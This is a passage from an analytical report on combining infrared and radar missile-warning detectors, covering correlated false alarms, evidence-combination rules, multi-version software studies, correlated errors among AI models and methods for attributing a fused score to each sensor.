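independent measurements. At a correlation of 0.1, two measurements are worth 1.8 independent ones, so little is lost. In the alarm example, one alarm multiplies the odds by 10³, and two alarms with the same correlation multiply them by 10⁴ instead of 10⁶. Counting in powers of ten, the pair is worth only 1.3 alarms. An engineer used to combining measurements might dismiss a correlation of 0.1 that removes most of the second alarm's value.

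### Belief masses and the cautious rule

Bayes' theorem requires a prior probability of attack. Dempster-Shafer theory is an alternative that lets an analyst leave part of the belief uncommitted. For missile warning, the analyst divides a total mass of 1 among "attack", "no attack" and "unknown" (it could be either). A mass of 0.9 on attack and 0.1 on unknown differs from a 90 per cent probability of attack because the 0.1 does not count as evidence against an attack. One interpretation is that the detector has a 0.1 chance of being broken, in which case its report is not evidence either way.

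Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from one by every mass from the other. For example, infrared and radar might each assign a mass of 0.9 to attack and 0.1 to unknown.

| | Radar: attack, 0.9 | Radar: unknown, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Infrared: attack, 0.9** | Attack, 0.81 | Attack, 0.09 |
| **Infrared: unknown, 0.1** | Attack, 0.09 | Unknown, 0.01 |

The three "attack" products add up to 0.99. When the sources contradict each other, some products combine "attack" with "no attack", which can't both be true. The rule discards those products and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

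Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 is correct only if the two detectors break independently. If a single fault breaks both, there is still a 0.1 chance that neither report means anything, and the mass on attack should stay at 0.9. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) calls independence of the sources the only essential restriction on the rule. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) states the general idea as "no elementary item of evidence should be counted twice", but adds that people often know two sources overlap without being able to describe how.

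This may matter for *Infrared multi-sensor fusion recognition method based on ISVM-DS*, one of the Chinese papers on telling warheads from decoys. The "DS" probably stands for Dempster-Shafer, and the sensors all work in infrared bands. Anything that distorts the infrared signal in several bands at once could make the sensors' agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

Denœux's cautious rule is meant for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. For simple reports like those in the table, Dempster's rule multiplies the two "unknown" masses, while the cautious rule keeps the smaller one. If both masses are 0.1, the cautious rule leaves 0.1 on unknown and 0.9 on attack. Adding copies of a report therefore doesn't change the result, but neither does adding a weaker report that agrees with it. If the radar report put only 0.6 on attack, Dempster's rule would give 0.96, and the cautious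 rule would still give 0.9.

The cautious rule discounts agreement between the sensors but not contradiction. Suppose infrared assigns 0.9 to attack and radar assigns 0.9 to no attack, with each assigning 0.1 to unknown. After scaling, both rules give about 0.47 to attack, 0.47 to no attack and 0.05 to unknown. Using the cautious rule would therefore make radar less able to confirm an alarm but no less able to cast doubt on one, which is better for nuclear warning than the reverse.

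The cautious rule can also discount too much. Suppose infrared and radar share some processed data that would justify a belief of 0.8 in an attack, and each also has data of its own that would justify 0.5. Each source then reports 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.9. Counting all the data once gives 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.95. Dempster's rule gives 0.99 because it counts the shared data twice. The cautious rule gives 0.9 because it treats the two sources' separate data as if they were the same data.

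### Combining position estimates

A similar problem arises when a warning system combines two estimates of a missile's position. Variance measures the uncertainty of an estimate. If two independent estimates each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.5. *State Estimation* (2026) points out that using the same formula to combine an estimate with a copy of itself also halves the stated variance, although the copy adds no information. In another of its examples, two parties take turns sending each other their estimates. If each starts with a variance of 1 and treats every message as independent, the stated variance after ten messages is 1/144. Two command centres that kept exchanging and merging their assessments could make the same mistake.

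Covariance intersection avoids this. For estimates of one coordinate with variances A and B, the combined variance V comes from

1/V = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen to make V small. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula never counts more than one full estimate's worth of evidence. In the example in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates with a variance of 1 keep a combined variance of 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that the method does not become overconfident whatever the true correlation is. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, proved that no tighter bound is possible for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown.

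Engineers often know which errors the two sensors could share. Random noise in a radar and in an infrared telescope should be independent, but both tracks may share an error in the clock or the coordinates. Split covariance intersection, the subject of *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), separates the independent part of the error from the part that may be correlated. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, half of it independent and half possibly correlated, the combined variance is 0.75.

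If the uncertainty of a fused track were understated, the predicted impact area would be too small. It could then exclude the harmless place where the missile would actually land, such as Kamchatka in the alert of March 1980, and lead to overconfidence that an attack was under way.

### What caution costs

Treating two independent alarms as copies leaves the estimated odds of attack at 1 in 1,000 when they should be even. The radar could then never raise anyone's confidence in a satellite alarm. Always treating the alarms as copies would therefore remove the benefit of dual phenomenology, which the Chair-Varshney rule exaggerates.

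Denœux tested both rules in a simulation with two classes of object and ten measured features, nine of which could be correlated. The independence rule did better when the correlation was zero, and the cautious rule did better when it was 0.5 or 0.9, so neither rule is a safe default for accuracy. A rule between the two had intermediate results in all three cases.

Shao and colleagues measured the harm from double counting, using language models in place of sensor software. They gave the models six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, each with a 65 per cent chance of being right. The researchers generated the questions themselves, so they could calculate the exact probability for each case. They then told the models to count each source only once.

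| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Average squared error of counting each source once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

When the reports were independent, two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, which is the squared error of an answer about 21 percentage points off. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases, and its answers improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how dependent the reports really are and on how the system would combine them without the instruction.

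A warning system could report a range of odds instead of assuming a single figure for the dependence. If engineers could justify only that c was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the system could report odds between 1 to 100 and even. An officer might find that range frustrating, but a single figure would hide how much it depended on the assumed value of c. If leaders need one figure for an irreversible decision, it makes sense to use the cautious end of the range, for the same reason that it makes sense to require both sensors.

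### Whether joint training learns the dependence

Unlike the Chair-Varshney rule and Dempster's rule, a jointly trained model can learn that two sensors tend to err together. Its training examples contain pairs of readings, and nothing in training requires it to treat them as independent. If sunlit clouds often came with radar clutter in the training data, the model could learn that this combination was weak evidence of an attack. Shao and colleagues cite a network called IFNet that learns how to weight sensors when the correlation between their noise is unknown.

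Late fusion cannot represent such a pattern if its last layer only adds up the branches' scores. A radar score then changes the total by the same amount whatever the infrared score is, which is correct for independent errors but leaves no way to correct for double counting case by case. If each detector independently catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and c is 1 in 10, the odds of an attack when the infrared detector is silent should be about a million times as high after a radar alarm as after radar silence. When the infrared detector has alarmed, they should be only about 9,000 times as high. Early and intermediate fusion can represent this difference because they have layers that process both sensors' data together.

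The greater problem is missing examples. Some shared causes would appear in the training data, since space launches and missile tests can set off both sensors without being attacks. Faults that affect both channels may be too rare to appear. At Marsh's rate of one false alarm a year, a shared cause behind 1 per cent of them would produce a joint false alarm about once a century. If the data contained none, every training example with two alarms of that kind would be an attack, probably a simulated one. The network could fit all of them by treating two alarms as near proof of an attack, and the training error would not correct this. It could then be more overconfident than the Chair-Varshney rule, which at least derives a rate of joint false alarms from the two separate rates.

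More data of the same kind might not help either. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, prove that no rule given only the numerical values of two identical outputs can determine whether they came from one observation or two. Their work concerns robots that hand objects to people, but the point is general. If a faulty computer generated an infrared track and a radar track that were numerically identical to real ones, a model could not detect their common origin without a record of where each track came from.

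Jin and colleagues give their robot system such a record. The system groups outputs that come from the same camera image, keeps only the support that all the outputs in a group share, and adds up the groups. None of its 720 responses changed when the researchers used up to eight copies of each output. But they stress that separate groups are not necessarily statistically independent. A record could show that infrared and radar data had passed through the same computer, but not that both sensors had correctly detected a harmless rocket.

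Double counting can improve a model's ordinary accuracy scores. In four of 12 tests on handwritten digits, Jin and colleagues found that counting copies as separate evidence improved two standard measures of the predicted probabilities. It also made the system worse at ranking its answers by how safe they were to accept. An engineer who chose a fusion model by its average error could therefore pick one that counted evidence twice.

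Engineers could add simulated shared faults to the training data. The network would then learn that two alarms can have a common cause, but the rate it learned would be the one the engineers chose. If they set c to 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10, the network would overstate the odds after two alarms about tenfold. The rate would still be an assumption, but it would be built into the training data instead of written in a formula where someone could check it.

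## Measuring whether two detectors err together

To find out how often the radar gives a false alarm when the infrared detector has already given one, engineers have to run both detectors on the same events and count how often both are wrong. They have to count false alarms and missed detections separately, because two detectors might rarely give false alarms together and still miss the same faint missiles.

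### Four indices from one table

Suppose both detectors process a million looks when no attack is under way. Each gives 1,000 false alarms, and 11 of them coincide.

| | No radar alarm | False radar alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **No infrared alarm** | 998,011 | 989 |
| **False infrared alarm** | 989 | 11 |

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) collects formulas for summarising such a table. N is the number of looks on which neither detector errs, I the number on which only the infrared detector errs, R the number on which only the radar errs, and B the number on which both err.

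The *double-fault rate* is B divided by the total, or 11 in a million. Independent errors would give 1 in a million.

The *correlation coefficient* runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent errors:

ρ = (N × B − I × R) / √((N + I)(R + B)(N + R)(I + B)) = 0.01

*Yule's Q* has the same range and the same numerator but a different denominator:

Q = (N × B − I × R) / (N × B + I × R) = 0.84

*Chance-corrected agreement*, or kappa, starts from how often the detectors are both right or both wrong, which here is 99.8022 per cent of looks. Since each is right 99.9 per cent of the time, independent detectors would agree on 99.8002 per cent. Kappa divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

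κ = (0.998022 − 0.998002) / (1 − 0.998002) = 0.01

The same million looks therefore give a value of 0.01 or 0.84, depending on the index. A contractor could truthfully report a correlation of 0.01 for a system whose detectors produce eleven times as many joint false alarms as independent detectors would.

Correlation and kappa are also hard to interpret when the two error rates differ. Suppose the radar gave only 100 false alarms, all during infrared false alarms. Q would be 1, but the correlation would be only 0.32 and kappa 0.18. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), a study of pairs of language models, deals with this by dividing the correlation by the highest value the two error rates allow, which gives 1 in this example.

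For a system that requires both sensors, the double-fault rate matters most because it is the rate of confirmed false alarms. Dividing B by the number of infrared false alarms gives the share that the radar confirms, here 11 in 1,000, which is needed to calculate the odds after two alarms. The radar still blocks 98.9 per cent of the infrared detector's false alarms, so it is a good check, though much weaker than independence would imply.

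### Why a correlation of 0.01 matters

When both detectors have a false-alarm rate of p, the earlier formula gives a joint false-alarm rate of

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The rarer the false alarms are, the more the second term matters.

| False-alarm rate of each detector | Joint false alarms at a correlation of 0.01, compared with independence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.09 times as many |
| 1 in 100 | 2 times |
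| 1 in 1,000 | 11 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 times |

Results from fields with frequent errors can therefore mislead. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge the same true-or-false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted changed little. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Gorbett and colleagues reasonably conclude that choosing a model by its family does little to prevent shared errors. But their models were wrong often enough to share many errors by chance. In the million looks above, chance accounts for only one of the 11 joint false alarms, and halving the correlation would reduce the total to six.

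### Programs written separately

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without consulting each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes, decided whether they came from a threatening object, and if so signalled the launch of an interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

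Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Versions 8 and 20 show how bad the overlap could be. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed all of those and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures. The correlation between their failures was still only 0.59, because version 20 failed those 613 tests that version 8 passed.

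About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, several programs had to check whether three radar echoes lay on a straight line, which they do when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

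Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem and from programs of at most 1,004 lines, and that it didn't show using several programs to be pointless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that when three of the programs voted, the trio was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. The result also applies less directly to missile warning because all 27 programs received identical data, while infrared and radar detectors receive different data.

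Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote to the original specification. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs computed the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which the task called for. Using different programming languages did not reliably help. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

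The correlation was undefined for another 615 pairs of programs written in different languages, because at least one program in each pair never failed. The same problem would be common in missile warning. If a detector raises no false alarms in a test, the test provides no estimate of how often its false alarms would coincide with another detector's.

### Shared difficulty

Two detectors can fail together even if their builders share nothing, provided that both find the same cases hard. Eckhardt and Lee put this into a model in 1985. In their model, each case x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that developers might write would fail on it. Two programs developed separately both fail on case x with probability θ(x)², so on any given case their failures are independent. Averaging over all cases gives

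P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is the rate for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so otherwise joint failures are more common than independence predicts. Seeing one program fail suggests that the case is a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

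P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

In an invented example, an infrared detector and a radar detector each face hard conditions on one look in 1,000, and then have a 50 per cent chance of giving a false alarm. On all other looks the chance is one in 2,000. Each detector therefore has an overall false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000.

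| When conditions are hard | Joint false alarms per million looks |
|---|---|
| On the same looks for both detectors | 250 |
| At unrelated times | 1 |
| Never on the same look for both | 0.75 |

This is probably the best theoretical argument for using detectors that rely on different physics. Sunlit clouds are hard for an infrared detector and easy for a radar, while a dead rocket body is the reverse. But a research rocket on an unusual path is hard for both. Even if such rockets made up only 1% of each detector's hard looks, they would add about 2.5 joint false alarms per million looks, more than all the others combined.

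Littlewood and colleagues accept that using different physical principles reduces correlation between physical failures of the sensors. They warn that this does not extend to design faults in the processing, so any claim of low correlation there needs its own evidence. They also stress that both models describe averages over all the programs that developers might produce, so a particular pair may be much better or much worse.

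### Correlated errors between AI models

Recent studies of language models report the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposed CAPA, a chance-corrected index for this comparison.

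In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Allowing for how much human annotators disagreed about each item removed only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which difficulty means difficulty for the programs. An item that people find easy might still be hard for all nine models.

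The error rates of two detectors and the correlation between their errors determine exactly how often both err together, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often three do. In one test, Chen found that all 67 language models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 3.0 per cent, is above the prediction.

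If a warning system added a third detector, testing the detectors in pairs would not be enough to establish whether all three err independently. For example, three detectors could each have a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, with zero correlation between every pair. If all three are fully independent, they give a false alarm together once in a billion looks. But if a rare shared fault causes every coincidence, they could do so once in a million looks.

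These studies are only indirect evidence about missile warning. Their models answered identical questions and most had learned from overlapping text, but infrared and radar networks take different inputs, though they may share labels and simulators. Still, the studies show that buying detectors from different companies is a poor substitute for measuring how often they err together.

### Redundant sensors in vehicles

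Vehicle research is closer to missile warning because the redundant detectors use different sensors, but the evidence is more limited. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested neural networks that viewed three-dimensional images of handwritten digits from different directions. It concluded that such networks should not be assumed independent, even when their data come from different sources. It also states that the results do not apply directly to sensors as physically different as camera, lidar and radar.

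*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies the ways vehicle sensors fail and provides software to simulate those faults. It reports that the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well for an isolated environmental problem, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. Software faults can break this assumption by freezing or delaying data before fusion. Calibration faults can also break it by shifting the position data while each sensor still appears healthy. Routine checks of each sensor in a missile warning system could miss the same kind of fault.

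A catalogue of faults shows how errors could coincide but not how often they do. There seem to be no public counts of joint false alarms from infrared and radar warning detectors.

### How many trials a proof needs

If two detectors give joint false alarms at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If the joint false alarm rate is r per trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n trials without a joint false alarm, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials in total if one joint false alarm occurs. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which agrees with Littlewood and colleagues' figure of 4,600 failure-free trials to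 show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

A test with no joint false alarms can make independence seem better supported than it is. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, independence predicts a joint rate of one in a million. The true joint rate could still be three times that after a million looks without a joint false alarm.

Missile warning data doesn't need labeling, because nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States and so every past attack alarm was false. At one look every ten seconds, three million looks take less than a year. But successive looks are not independent, because a cloud that reflects sunlight into the satellite on one look will probably still do so on the next. If only one look an hour counted as an independent trial, three million trials would take 342 years.

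Even one joint false alarm in a million looks would mean about three a year, which is far too many for nuclear warning. If T years pass without a joint false alarm, the same calculation puts the rate below 3/T a year. Fifty years without one would therefore put the rate below about one in 17 years. Confirming Marsh's expected wait of 19,467 years in this way would take about 58,000 years without a joint false alarm.

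Engineers can save effort by examining only the looks on which the infrared detector gives a false alarm. If the radar also gives a false alarm on none of 300 such looks, they can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate on these looks is below 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need 3,000 such looks, again with no radar false alarms. They could collect these faster by lowering the infrared threshold, but how often the radar errs during mild infrared errors may not predict how often it errs during extreme ones.

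### What other tests can add

Knight and Leveson thought 200 realistic unusual radar events a sensible number for testing a real tracking program, because such events are expensive to produce. A program that passes all 200 probably has a failure rate below 1.5 per cent. One of their programs passed its 200 tests and then failed nearly 1 per cent of the million tests that followed.

Engineers can get more from a small number of tests by dividing events into classes S₁, S₂ and so on. Littlewood and colleagues give the rule for combining the results:

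P(both err) = P(both err | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(both err | S₂) × P(S₂) + …

For example, sunlight might reflect off clouds towards the satellite on one look in 10,000. If both detectors give false alarms on the same two of 1,000 such looks, these conditions contribute about one joint false alarm in five million looks. Random testing would need about ten million looks to include 1,000 of these cases. Testers can use the smaller sample only if they know how common each class of conditions is, and the total across classes leaves out any that nobody thought to test.

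Deliberately hard cases are good for finding shared failures but can't give an overall rate unless engineers weight them in this way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that twelve AI models had written for 224 problems. On ordinary tests, 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72 per cent did. Part of this increase may reflect the larger number of edge-case tests, which makes any given correlation easier to detect. Even so, the programs did not fail more independently on hard cases, and a warning system matters most in unusual conditions.

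Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, such as a wrong clock signal or corrupted data on a shared line, and recording whether both detectors raise an alarm. It is the most direct test for common causes, but somebody still has to estimate how often each fault occurs, and that estimate may be little better than a guess. If clock faults happened once in ten years, and 30 of 100 injected clock faults set off both detectors, clock faults would cause a joint false alarm about once in 33 years.

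Test launches are the best evidence on whether both detectors miss the same missiles, and on whether both mistake a harmless missile for an attack, because they provide real plumes and real radar tracks. But there are few of them, and three hundred launches without a joint miss would show only that the joint-miss rate is below about 1 per cent for missiles and trajectories like those tested.

Simulation can easily supply three million trials. However, if the simulator generates infrared and radar clutter separately, the false alarms will be close to independent, and the test will only reflect an assumption made by the simulator's designers. Simulation is more useful for testing how the detectors respond to a shared cause that the designers deliberately include.

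### Why one fused score is not enough

All these methods need a separate result from each detector for every event. A fused model that returns one score gives engineers only the total number of false alarms, and very different models could have the same total. For example, a model might give 11 false alarms in a million looks because the infrared data suggested an attack 1,000 times and the radar data blocked all but 11. It might also get that result by ignoring the radar and processing the infrared data unusually well. In the second case, the radar would offer no protection against a new kind of infrared error.

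To fill in the table, engineers would need a separate alarm output from each branch, set by that branch's own threshold. Early fusion has no separate branches, and in intermediate fusion the infrared data may influence the radar output. Engineers could check for this by replaying one radar recording with several different infrared recordings. If the infrared data had no influence, the radar output would stay the same every time.

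Late fusion passes that check, but joint training may leave a branch too weak for its output to be useful, so engineers would also need to count each branch's missed detections. For example, a radar branch that never raised an alarm would share no false alarms with the infrared branch, but it would also never confirm an attack.

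## Tracing a fused verdict back to its sensors

A duty officer who receives a fused score of 0.96 needs to know whether the infrared and radar data each support an alarm. Premise 3 is that the score does not show this. Engineers can try to recover this information by attribution, estimating how much each sensor contributed to the model's output. If attribution worked well enough, a fused model could display each sensor's share beside its score, and premise 3 would be much weaker.

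### What replaces a removed sensor

The most direct test is to remove the radar data, run the model again and see how far the score falls. A trained network still needs some radar input, so the tester has to replace the data with something else, and the result depends on the replacement.

In the summed-evidence rule from the earlier worked example, the score is 4(x + z) − 16, where x is the infrared reading and z is the radar reading. If a fault pushes the infrared reading to 7 while the radar correctly reads 0, the score is 12, which is high enough for an alarm. Each sensor's contribution is the change in the score when its real reading replaces a substitute reading.

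| Replacement for each sensor's reading | Infrared's contribution | Radar's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the average in quiet periods | +28 | 0 |
| 2, the neutral value | +20 | −8 |
| 4, the average in an attack | +12 | −16 |

The radar seems to have played no part when its input is replaced with 0, but it counts against the alarm when the neutral value is used, which the officer needs to know. All three rows are correct, but they address different questions, so a display that showed only "radar: 0" would badly mislead the officer even though the figure is accurate.

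Zeros are nonetheless a common replacement for missing data. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) compared them with two alternatives in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*. Their models use tissue images and gene activity to predict how long brain tumour patients will survive. In one model, the share of the score that depended on the combination of the two was 3.03 per cent when average data replaced the missing kind, 3.51 per cent with another patient's data, and 12.13 per cent with zeros. They attribute the last figure to zeros being unlike the model's normal inputs.

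Permutation replaces one modality's data with real data from another case, which avoids unnatural inputs. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) define a modality's score as the model's normal accuracy minus its accuracy after such swaps, averaged over a test set. They found that newer, more accurate models for answering questions about pictures relied less on the pictures than older models did.

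In missile warning, a radar reading swapped in at random would nearly always come from another look with no attack, so accuracy would hardly change and the perceptual score would be close to zero even for a model that relied heavily on radar. Adding many simulated attacks to the test set would help, but *SHAPE* (2022) points out that swaps within a class and swaps between classes shift the result in opposite directions and can cancel out.

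When a model's answer is wrong, accuracy is also a poor guide to which sensors it used. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object that a model may use a modality and still give the wrong answer. Suppose both sensors' data wrongly suggest an attack, and either alone would trigger an alarm. Removing the radar data leaves the answer wrong, so accuracy does not change and the radar seems unused.

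Engineers can use attention weights without replacing any data, because they read directly how much weight the network gives each part of the data. But Parcalabescu and Frank note that the weights cannot show that a piece of data lowered the score. In the tumour study, the weights had a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured interaction between the two kinds of data. In the earlier driving experiments, a similar weight stayed well above zero even without any lidar data.

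### Contribution is not confirmation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the sensors and the payoff is the score. Engineers add the sensors one at a time, record how much each raises the score, and average over every possible order. Write v(x, z) for the score with both sensors, v(x) and v(z) for the scores with one, and v(∅) for the score with neither. The infrared sensor's Shapley value is then

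φ_x = ½[v(x) − v(∅)] + ½[v(x, z) − v(z)]

and swapping x and z gives the radar's. The two values always add up to v(x, z) − v(∅).

The table applies this to three invented events, with a score of 0 when there is no data at all.

| Event | Infrared alone | Radar alone | Both | Shapley values (infrared, radar) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.48, 0.48 | −0.94 |
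| Only the combination is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48, 0.48 | +0.96 |
| Radar contradicts infrared | 0.95 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.63, −0.32 | −0.64 |

When either sensor is enough, each gets credit of half of 0.95 plus half of 0.01, which is 0.48. When both sensors are needed, each gets half of 0 plus half of 0.96, which is also 0.48. A display that gave each sensor half the credit would look identical in both events, but the sensors provide two separate confirmations only when each scores 0.95 by itself.

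If neither sensor's data produces a score alone, neither sensor has detected a missile by itself. The high joint score might come from a faint plume and a faint radar track that match in place and time, which would be real evidence of a launch, or from a chance pairing of noise that resembles something in the simulated training data. In both cases, the score depends entirely on both readings being right.

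A sensor contributes to the fused score if replacing its data would change that score, and it confirms if its data alone would justify an alarm. A both-sensors rule requires confirmation from each sensor, so officers need the two single-sensor scores as well as the fused score. Dividing credit for the fused score between the sensors cannot replace the single-sensor scores.

Some methods report the interaction separately, as in the last column of the table. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, calculate it as

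v(x, z) − v(x) − v(z) + v(∅)

Ordinary Shapley values split this interaction equally between the two sensors, so they cannot separate the first two events. The interaction itself does separate them, but *MultiSHAP* (2025) interprets a negative interaction as either redundancy or conflict, and the table has one of each. The single-sensor scores are easier to read and distinguish redundancy from conflict.

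Two scores of 0.95 do not prove that the sensors are independent, because a single error, such as the simulated attack that got into NORAD's computers in 1979, could have produced both. The fused score offers a clue. Suppose the scores are probabilities and the training data contained equal numbers of attacks and quiet periods. Each score alone then implies odds of 19 to 1 that an attack is under way. If the sensors' errors were conditionally independent, the two together would give odds of 361 to 1, or a score of 0.997, but the fused score of 0.96 gives only 24 to 1. Either the model has learned that the sensors tend to err together, or it makes poor use of their agreement.

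### How well the methods agree

Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP splits a picture and a sentence into pieces and estimates a Shapley value for each piece. It then sums the absolute values for each modality and reports each sum as a share of the total. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) criticises it for discarding the direction of contributions and the interactions between modalities. In the example of the faulty infrared reading, with neutral replacements, the radar would receive a 29 per cent share of an alarm that its data contradicted.

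Different methods can also rank the modalities differently in the same model. LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, was right 72.5 per cent of the time with both inputs, 31 per cent without the picture and 8 per cent without the question. The larger drop without the question suggests that text matters more, although Parcalabescu and Frank think it reflects the task more than the model. The perceptual score is also higher for text, at 41.6 against 32.5 for the picture, but text's share under MM-SHAP is 51.5 per cent, which is practically even. On tests of matching captions to pictures, its MM-SHAP share was only 41.9 per cent.

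Nobody knows which modality is dominant in LXMERT, so Hasić and colleagues built classifiers whose dominant modality they did know. Each input paired a coloured digit with a line of text containing an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to identify the digit in the picture and another to report the number in the text. They then counted how often each method correctly identified the dominant modality. The table gives results for five of the methods they compared.

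| Method | Right when the picture decides | Right when the text decides |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual attribution | 100% | 100% |

Three methods did worse than a coin toss on one classifier. MM-SHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values from small pieces of the input, but they failed in opposite directions. The two methods that were always right treat each modality as a single unit and report the interaction separately. Hasić and colleagues developed counterfactual attribution, which replaces the data with a realistic version edited until the model's output changes.

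This is encouraging, but the test was easy because only one modality mattered in each classifier. It shows that a good method can detect when one sensor dominates a model. An officer has the harder problem of determining whether each of two sensors that both matter would support an alarm on its own.

Computing time is a serious obstacle only for some methods. Counterfactual attribution took 45 to 71 seconds per input, and Hasić and colleagues recommend it for auditing rather than live use. In a submarine attack, it would take a fifth to a third of the 3.5 minutes available at best, according to Marsh's figures. MM-SHAP took 2 to 15 seconds. InterSHAP needs only four runs of the model when there are two modalities, and Swift and colleagues used it to analyze data from 575 patients in about three minutes, or a third of a second each.

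### Credit for a sensor with no data

There is no radar data in the first minutes of an attack, but an attribution method may still assign part of the fused verdict to radar. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution. He took 307 patients with complete records, hid every combination of four costly tests, and had a model predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease. Between 12 and 23 per cent of the attribution went to hidden tests, depending on how the model filled the gaps. When all four tests were hidden, the share was 28 to 45 per cent. Explicitly marking missing data gave the lowest figures but did not eliminate the problem.

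A similar fault in a warning system could attribute a fifth of an alarm to the radar while the missile was still below the radar's horizon. A hurried officer might mistake that for partial confirmation from the radar.

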